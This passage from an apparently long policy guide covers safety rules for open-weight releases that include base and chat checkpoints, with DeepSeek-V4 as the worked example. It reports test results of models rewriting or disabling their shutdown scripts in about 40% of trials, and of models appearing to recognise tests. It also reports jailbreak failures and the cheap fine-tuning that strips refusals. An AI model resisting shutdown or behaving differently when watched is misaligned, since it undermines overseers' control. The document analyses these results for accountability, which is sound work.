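Older model families may have a loophole. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the extension covers "such models throughout their entire lifecycle". A developer could argue that the later deadline also applies to a base checkpoint from an old pretraining run, even if it first publishes that checkpoint in 2026.

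### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its Safety and Security chapter for models with systemic risk. In risk assessment, the chapter's definition of "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced version, the corresponding version with few or no safeguards, and any versions in wide use.

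The chapter doesn't mention base models by name, and its example of a version with few safeguards is a helpful-only model. But a base model still falls within the definition if it contributes to the risk. A company that has signed the code and publishes a base model should therefore assess it, or show that it doesn't contribute to the risk.

Before release, signatories must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must describe every version they will make available and how the versions differ in safeguards and risk. This is close to the inventory a reviewer would want, although signatories can keep the full report confidential. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full ability, which is similar to measuring the safety gap.

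Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, requires testers to use state-of-the-art methods, including fine-tuning, and to reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Testers must also at least match the skill of the misusers in the scenarios they assess.

The appendix doesn't specify a checkpoint, so it covers the base model only indirectly. If a realistic misuser could download the base model and train it, a test that matches that person's abilities has to include such training. A signatory might still meet the requirement by testing a helpful-only version of the chat model, if it had evidence that this version was more dangerous than anything people could make from the base model.

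The code also requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A company would find it hard to meet this requirement with a durable safeguard on the chat model alone if it also published an equally dangerous base model.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Signatories can skip some of this work for a model that is no riskier than a reference model. They don't have to bring in outside evaluators, for example, or publish a summary of their report. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

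1. It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. It has no known difference, including in its safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

Samwald and colleagues define "model" as a single version for these comparisons, so a company could try to use its fully assessed chat model as the reference for its base model. The base model might well pass the second condition, because base models often score lower than chat models. But it would normally fail the third, because it lacks the chat model's safety tuning.

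The company could reply that the chat model's refusals are easy to remove anyway, but it would then have to show that the chat model's risk was acceptable without them.

A company can use a model as the reference without fully assessing it if the model was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, the company knows it well, and the company has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This is a weakness, because the reference might be an old chat model whose worst case nobody has measured.

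### What open-source status changes

Providers of open-source models are exempt from three duties. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

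To qualify, the provider must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model for free, and must publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. The permissively licensed Qwen3.8 model appears to meet the licence conditions, but the larger model in the same family doesn't, because bigger businesses have to negotiate or pay.

GLM-5.3 is a harder case because its licence requires resellers with very high revenue to pass a safety review. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions but rejects limits based on the number of users. A revenue limit falls somewhere between the two.

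These conditions also affect a provider that wants to restrict its base model. It may check users' identities without losing the exemption, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly. Offering the base model only to approved researchers would probably fail the conditions, because the European Commission defines access as a right for "anyone interested". Since the base and chat checkpoints count as one model, it is unclear whether an otherwise open chat model would lose its exemption if the base were restricted.

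### Who answers for a modified model

Someone else who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

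Removing refusals takes far less compute than the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk. Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of processor time to remove them from GLM-5.3. If each processor performed 10^15 operations a second, the total was about 8 × 10^21 operations, or roughly 0.24% of the threshold.

The test therefore doesn't measure what matters for misuse. The Commission could still treat a small but dangerous change as significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying principle refers to systemic risk. But the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, and most people who post altered versions can expect not to become providers.

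A modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the modification and its training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new version is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must meet all the duties for such models.

The Commission holds modifiers responsible for changes above the threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect the risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, such as the removal of refusals. The code supports this inference by listing "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of risk. However, neither text makes the original provider liable for what a modifier does, and the guidelines don't cover liability law.

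### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall couldn't retrieve weights people had already downloaded.

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, also writes that the Office now expects providers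 to have checked which rules apply and prepared their documents.

The best-known inquiries concern safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a further request in November about how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed in response. These inquiries don't show how the Commission would treat an unassessed base model.

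Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*, reports that under draft EU procedural rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, with a maximum of ten years. A provider might therefore have to explain a release decision long after making it, which is a good reason to keep dated records for each checkpoint.

The code also remains in use. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) advises signatories on who inside the company should manage, monitor and check systemic risk. A company that releases base and chat models together could apply this advice by making someone responsible for the base model as well as the chat product.

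Enforcement still relies heavily on what providers report. Uuk summarises an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims. For a release with several models, one easy check would be to compare the versions named in the provider's report with the files on its download pages.

### California and New York

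California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

The statute has no equivalent of the EU's lifecycle rule, so each checkpoint seems to have its own total. A base model and its chat model could therefore fall on different sides of the compute threshold. In an invented example, pretraining takes 9 × 10^25 operations and post-training another 2 × 10^25, which brings the chat model's total to 1.1 × 10^26.

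| Checkpoint | Total operations | Likely status in the EU | Likely status in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9 × 10^25 | Part of one model with presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| Chat model | 1.1 × 10^26 | Part of the same model | Frontier model |

California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deployment includes letting others copy or modify the model, so the requirement covers open-weight releases. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. In the example, the developer would have to publish a report on the chat model but apparently not on the base model.

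If both checkpoints were above the threshold, the base model would itself be a frontier model. A developer might still try to cover both with one report, and the statute doesn't define how large a modification must be to count as substantial. But it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models. A developer that presented a chat model's results as if they covered the base model might break this rule, though that is an inference.

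Responsibility for modified versions depends on who did the training. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. Someone who downloads a frontier model and uses little computing power to remove its refusals therefore doesn't appear to become a frontier developer.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. A developer should compare its checkpoints with the amended definitions, because the June version could give the wrong answer for a distilled model in the same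 release.

### US federal policy

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to addressing mixed releases. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" included models that people could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks well. A developer's safeguards did not exempt a model, so a chat model could meet the definition even if it refused dangerous requests.

The order also led to a report on open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president. In July 2024 the NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the marginal risk and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

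President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. Federal testers still assess some of these models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3, but their assessments do not authorize a release. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so a developer should check that the California and New York laws still apply before relying on either.

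Some members of Congress are more concerned about where open models come from. A joint report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (November 2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It also warned that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in how the models behave. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations run. Such tracking would be more useful if it recorded the exact checkpoint.

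### Chinese guidance

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover developing a model without offering such a service. They therefore regulate the finished product more than the weights behind it.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published more detailed requirements in February 2024. A provider had to show that its service refused at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Because this tests the behaviour of the service, a company could pass with a chat model while also publishing an untested base model. The requirements also obliged providers who built on someone else's foundation model to use one already registered with the authorities, but they didn't include a separate test for untuned checkpoints.

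TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, notes that flaws in open models can spread to products built on them. It is guidance and doesn't settle whether a base model and a chat model count as one model. In practice, the company that offers a service has to meet the rules for it, even if another company trained the model. It is much less clear who is responsible for an altered model that someone runs privately.

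### Questions that no rule answers

Some questions about mixed releases remain open even after a careful reading of these texts:

- Does publishing an old base model count as a change? Under the EU code, a signatory must complete a new assessment before it makes a deliberate change to a model available. But a base model that comes out a year after the chat model hasn't itself changed.
- Is a distilled model part of the original's lifecycle? The Commission mentions distillation as a reason for its broad definition of a model, but doesn't specify when a smaller sibling counts as the same model.
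- Who answers for a merged model? Someone who combines a base and a chat model may do almost no new training. The one-third test doesn't make clear whether the training behind both originals counts towards the modification.
- Does a withheld base model still need protection from theft? Signatories must secure a model's weights until they publish them. If the base and chat checkpoints are one model, a company might argue that publishing the chat model ends this duty for both.
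- Must anyone test the checkpoints in combination? The EU code covers the versions that together create a risk, but it has no specific requirement to test what someone could do by combining them.

In the EU, a developer can ask the AI Office such questions. The office encourages informal contact while a model is still in training, and the best time to ask is before publishing the base model.

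## Write a safety statement that covers every checkpoint

After the tests, the comparison and the legal checks, a developer or reviewer still has to tell other people what the evidence covers. DeepSeek-V4 is a good example because the family includes two base models and outside groups have tested only some of its checkpoints.

### What the family contains

DeepSeek (2026) launched V4 as a preview on 24 April with two models, Pro and Flash, and the model card (DeepSeek, 2026) lists the same two. But the download page lists four checkpoints, because each model also has a base version. DeepSeek later replaced both finished models with official builds, bringing the total to six.

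| Checkpoint | Type | Weights | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash-Base | Base | 284 billion | Listed with the April preview |
| V4-Pro-Base | Base | 1.6 trillion | Listed with the April preview |
| V4-Flash | Chat and reasoning, preview | 284 billion | 24 April 2026 |
| V4-Pro | Chat and reasoning, preview | 1.6 trillion | 24 April 2026 |
| V4-Flash-0731 | Chat and reasoning, official | 304 billion | 31 July 2026 |
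| V4-Pro-0813 | Chat and reasoning, official | 1.65 trillion | 13 August 2026 |

The sizes of the official builds come from NVIDIA's catalogue page *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* and its page for Pro-0813. Both builds include a drafter, which probably explains why they are slightly larger than the previews. DeepSeek's model card lists the permissive MIT licence for the V4 weights, and NVIDIA lists the same licence for Pro-0813. The licence presumably covers the base models and Flash-0731 too, but a reviewer should check each download page.

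The safety statement also needs a note on several related models. Microsoft's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* mentions V4-Flash-DSpark, another version of Flash with a drafter, and NVIDIA (2026) has posted a compressed copy of Pro-0813. V4.1-Flash, from September, needs its own review, although its name suggests an update to V4. DeepSeek's *Change Log* describes it as the smallest model in a new architecture family. It has 552 billion weights, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, according to Franzen (2026) in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

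The change log also shows that DeepSeek redid only the post-training for Flash-0731, so Flash-Base is presumably the starting point for both versions of Flash. It's unclear from the log whether the two versions of Pro also share a base model.

Pro-Base is harder to run than the finished Pro because its files are larger. DeepSeek stores most of Pro-Base's weights in 8 bits each, for a total of about 1.6 terabytes, while Pro-0813 takes up 893 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*). The extra size is only a modest obstacle to misuse, because someone could compress the base model too.

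Pro may also be subject to the EU's rules on systemic risk. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Pro was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens and uses 49 billion of its weights for each token. At six operations per active weight per token, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. This estimate is rough and leaves out post-training, so the real total could be above the threshold. If it is, Pro-Base would probably be subject to the same duties as the finished model made from it.

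### What DeepSeek claims

DeepSeek's claims about V4 mostly concern capability. In the technical report, it says that Flash-Base beats its older V3.2 base model on most benchmarks, and that Pro-Base is its strongest base model in reasoning, coding, long documents and general knowledge. The report's table of contents lists no section on safety.

The model card gives no safety test results either. In it, DeepSeek describes how it tries to remove personal information from the training data, but this is a privacy measure and doesn't address weapons or cyberattacks. DeepSeek also publishes a cybersecurity score for each official build as evidence of better agent skills, though a reviewer could reasonably read the same score as a warning.

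DeepSeek's model card, announcements and change log contain no safety test of Flash-Base or Pro-Base, and neither do the published outside assessments. The right entry for both is "none found as of 5 December 2026" rather than "none exists", because a test could be in an academic paper or a private report.

### What outsiders tested

FAR.AI tested the Pro preview through DeepSeek's hosted service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct harmful request, but its safeguards failed almost completely under adversarial testing. A developer could truthfully advertise a 100% refusal rate based on the first result, even though the second shows that the refusals gave almost no protection against someone determined to misuse the model.

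FAR.AI used the hosted model, but the safeguards that failed there would almost certainly fail on a downloaded copy too, because it has the same training and none of the service's protections. A good result would be weaker evidence about the downloaded model, because the service's filters might have produced it.

The US testing centre CAISI evaluated V4-Pro in the month of the launch and estimated that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The estimate covers overall ability, not danger in any one field.

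EuroSafeAI, a Zurich-based project, gives Flash a D in its *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026). The overall score is "NaN / 100", and NaN is what software prints when a calculation has no valid answer. One component score is "undefined", and the evaluation period is the first quarter of 2026, which ended before DeepSeek released the model. A reviewer can record that the certificate exists but shouldn't rely on the grade.

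### Concordia AI's assessment of Pro-0813

The most thorough outside assessment is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026), which DeepSeek commissioned. Concordia AI states that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that they agreed on the fee in advance. These are sensible protections, but readers should still know that DeepSeek paid for the assessment. Concordia AI has also worked with Z.AI, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models.

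The tests covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared Pro-0813 with the April preview, two other open-weight models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that Pro-0813's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It was most concerned about two of them:

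- In cybersecurity, the model could help people find and exploit flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might make tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work easier for people with less knowledge.

GLM-5.3's availability helps to show that Pro-0813 adds little today, but not that it added little when DeepSeek released it, because Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights 15 days later, on 28 August. Being "below the state of the art" also doesn't mean that Pro-0813 is below every open model. In DeepSeek's own results, it scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on the CyberGym security test, 83.3 to 80.0. That result and the comparison with GLM-5.3 can both be right, since they come from different tests and GLM-5.3 may be stronger than Kimi K3.

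Concordia AI checked its logs for refusals that could have lowered the capability scores. However, it tested the model only through an API and could not retrain the weights as someone misusing the model could, so its capability findings are not a worst case.

Concordia AI's findings on restraint are less reassuring. When attackers adapted their attempts to the model's responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the field. Guardrails improved resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points. It also found that Pro-0813 was substantially safer than the April preview, but people who want to misuse the model can keep running the preview.

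### What "without guardrails" removed

In the best-known result, without guardrails, Pro-0813 rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails.

Concordia AI describes testing with and without "additional guardrails", and contrasts use without them with access through a "guarded API". Testing without the guardrails seems to have removed a layer of protection around the model and left the weights unchanged. Any refusals the model learned in training would have been present in both conditions. Concordia AI doesn't explain in its summary what the guardrails were or how they worked.

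According to DeepSeek's change log, developers using its hosted `deepseek-flash` model have been able since 13 November to turn on a safety check that reviews both the request and the answer, and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. Concordia AI may not have used this check, because `deepseek-flash` refers to V4.1-Flash. But protection can be optional even on a hosted service, so a reader can't tell from "tested through the API" whether any filter was on.

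If the guardrails worked by checking requests and answers, they stopped about 70% of the script rewriting (28 of the 40 percentage points) without changing the model's tendency to do it. The 40% figure is more relevant to someone who downloads the weights, unless they add a similar filter.

Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the cases came from tests designed to see whether the model would resist shutdown. Concordia AI's summary also doesn't give the number of cases, so the margin of error on the 28-point difference is unknown. It would be about 23 points with 25 cases in each condition, or about 12 points with 100. The model also often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown tests. This might have led it to behave better, or to treat the situation as a game and behave worse, so the direction of the error is unclear.

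The 40% figure is for the unguarded model as DeepSeek trained it. It doesn't apply to Pro-Base or to a version that someone has trained to ignore instructions.

### A similar figure for a different model

In October the Beijing group Fangcun AI published a result that is easy to confuse with Concordia AI's. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The rate fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

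This model was V4.1-Flash-1017, from the newer family. Although similar, the 39% and 40% results don't support a combined claim about "DeepSeek models", because the models, tests and conditions were all different. The drop to 2% also shows how much a single instruction can change the result. Fangcun AI also compared the model with earlier V4 systems, which AsiaOne doesn't name.

Fangcun AI ran its tests through the public API from 4 to 25 October, with no special access, but DeepSeek did not release the 1017 build until 17 October. Either some of the tests used the previous build, or the group spent the first 13 days on something else, such as the older models. Anyone who wants to cite the 39% would need to ask which build it came from.

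DeepSeek reuses model names on its hosted service, so it is easy to test the wrong build. A researcher who called `deepseek-v4-flash` in May, August and October would have tested the preview, then Flash-0731, then V4.1-Flash. Downloaded weights don't change like this, which is a good reason to repeat important tests on them.

### The evidence for each checkpoint

The table brings the claims and tests together. A dash means there was no test to describe.

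| Checkpoint | What DeepSeek claims | What outsiders tested | Safeguards present | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Base | Better than the V3.2 base model on most benchmarks | None found | – | Any safety test |
| Pro-Base | Its strongest base model | None found | – | Any safety test |
| Flash preview | Reasoning close to Pro's | EuroSafeAI: a certificate without a valid overall score | Unclear | A usable safety result |
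| Pro preview | Performance that rivals top closed models | CAISI: general capability. FAR.AI: resistance to adversarial requests. Concordia AI: comparison with Pro-0813 | In FAR.AI's test, the model's training and any filters on the hosted service | A worst-case test of the weights |
| Flash-0731 | Much better agent skills than the Pro preview | None found that names it | – | Any safety test |
| Pro-0813 | Much better agent skills than the preview | Concordia AI: five risk areas and resistance to attack | The model's training in both conditions, added guardrails in one | A definition of the guardrails and a worst-case test of the weights |

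Most of the evidence is about the two Pro models, although many more people can afford to run Flash. Among the finished models, the gap in evidence is probably most urgent for Flash-0731, because it beat the Pro preview on every agent test that DeepSeek reported for both. Flash-Base comes next, since a skilled team might be able to give it the same abilities without the refusals.

### A statement for the whole family

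An outside reviewer could summarise this evidence as follows.

> This statement covers the safety evidence, as of 5 December 2026, for six downloadable DeepSeek-V4 checkpoints: Flash-Base, Pro-Base, the preview versions of Flash and Pro, Flash-0731 and Pro-0813. It does not cover V4.1-Flash or copies that other people have altered. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test Pro-0813 through an API. In November 2026 Concordia AI judged the model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight and closed models in five areas. The comparison models included GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Pro-0813 could still help people exploit software flaws and carry out some biological tasks. In shutdown tests, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without added guardrails and 12% with them. The downloaded weights do not include those guardrails. The model often seemed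 to recognise tests, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. FAR.AI reported in May 2026 that the hosted Pro preview refused direct harmful requests, but that its safeguards failed almost completely under adversarial testing. The reviewer found no usable safety results for the Flash preview or Flash-0731, and no published safety tests of either base model. Results for the finished models do not show how the base models behave or what someone could train them to do. The reviewer also found no test of a V4 checkpoint that someone had retrained to comply with harmful requests or to be more dangerous. The evidence therefore does not establish how much the family adds to the risk of deliberate misuse.

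An overbroad statement might read, "The model is safe. It refuses 100% of harmful requests, and independent experts found its dangerous capabilities to be below the state of the art." This wording is invented, but the claims about refusals and capabilities are based on real results from different checkpoints, tested months apart.

| Overbroad wording | What the full statement has instead | Reason for the change |
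|---|---|---|
| "The model" | Six named checkpoints | People can download any of them, and the evidence differs for each |
| "is safe" | Separate findings on capability and behaviour | No test measured safety in general |
| "refuses 100% of harmful requests" | The Pro preview refused direct requests, but its safeguards failed under attack | The rate is for one kind of request and an older build |
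| "independent experts" | Concordia AI, commissioned by DeepSeek | Readers can judge the source and its independence |
| "below the state of the art" | Below the best models in November 2026, with three rivals named | The comparison goes out of date as models change |
| No mention of guardrails | Results with and without them | The weights come without the added protection |
| No mention of uncertainty | A warning that the model seemed to recognise tests | The measured rates may not match ordinary behaviour |
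| No mention of gaps | Four checkpoints without usable safety results, and no worst-case test | Readers might otherwise assume that the tests covered everything |

If a developer wants a single sentence for a launch post instead of the much longer full statement, an accurate one would be, "We have found usable outside safety results only for the two finished Pro models, and no published safety tests of the base models." This is less attractive than "the model is safe", but a company deciding whether to build on Flash-Base would learn that it has to do its own testing.

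DeepSeek could improve the statement with little effort by giving the number of shutdown cases, defining the guardrails and running Concordia AI's tests on Flash-0731. Testing the base models would take more work because they need different prompts or light instruction tuning, but DeepSeek already has the staff and computing power. Its December policy, if still in force, would at least require future model cards to summarise the risk assessment.

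### A checklist for reviewers

1. Does the statement name every downloadable checkpoint, including base models and later builds?
2. For each result, does it give the exact build, the date, the tester and who paid?
3. Does it specify whether the tester used the weights or a hosted service, and which safeguards were on?
4. Does it separate what the model usually does from what a determined person could make it do?
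5. Does it name the models in each comparison and give them equal preparation?
6. Does it give the number of cases and any reason to doubt the result?
7. Does it list what nobody has tested, and explain any result it carries over from another checkpoint?

### Signs of a weak statement

An average score for a whole model family can hide a checkpoint that did badly or that nobody tested. It can also combine unrelated risks. On EuroSafeAI's certificate, Flash scores about 48 for human rights and 96 for resistance to political and social harms, a difference that a single letter grade conceals. A reader should ask for the separate results and which checkpoint produced each one.

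Concordia AI's capability findings for Pro-0813 don't automatically apply to Pro-Base or to V4.1-Flash, which has a different architecture and a higher CyberGym score (88.1, compared with 83.3). When OpenAI reused its gpt-oss results, it at least gave a reason that reviewers can check (no added biology or cybersecurity data). A statement that the same results apply to "the V4 series", without a reason, gives reviewers little to check.

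A safety statement should not present a hosted service's results as those of the weights. If DeepSeek advertised the downloadable Pro-0813 with the 12% shutdown figure, it would be describing protection that downloaders don't receive. The statement should also give the 40% figure and explain that even this comes from a model nobody had deliberately altered.
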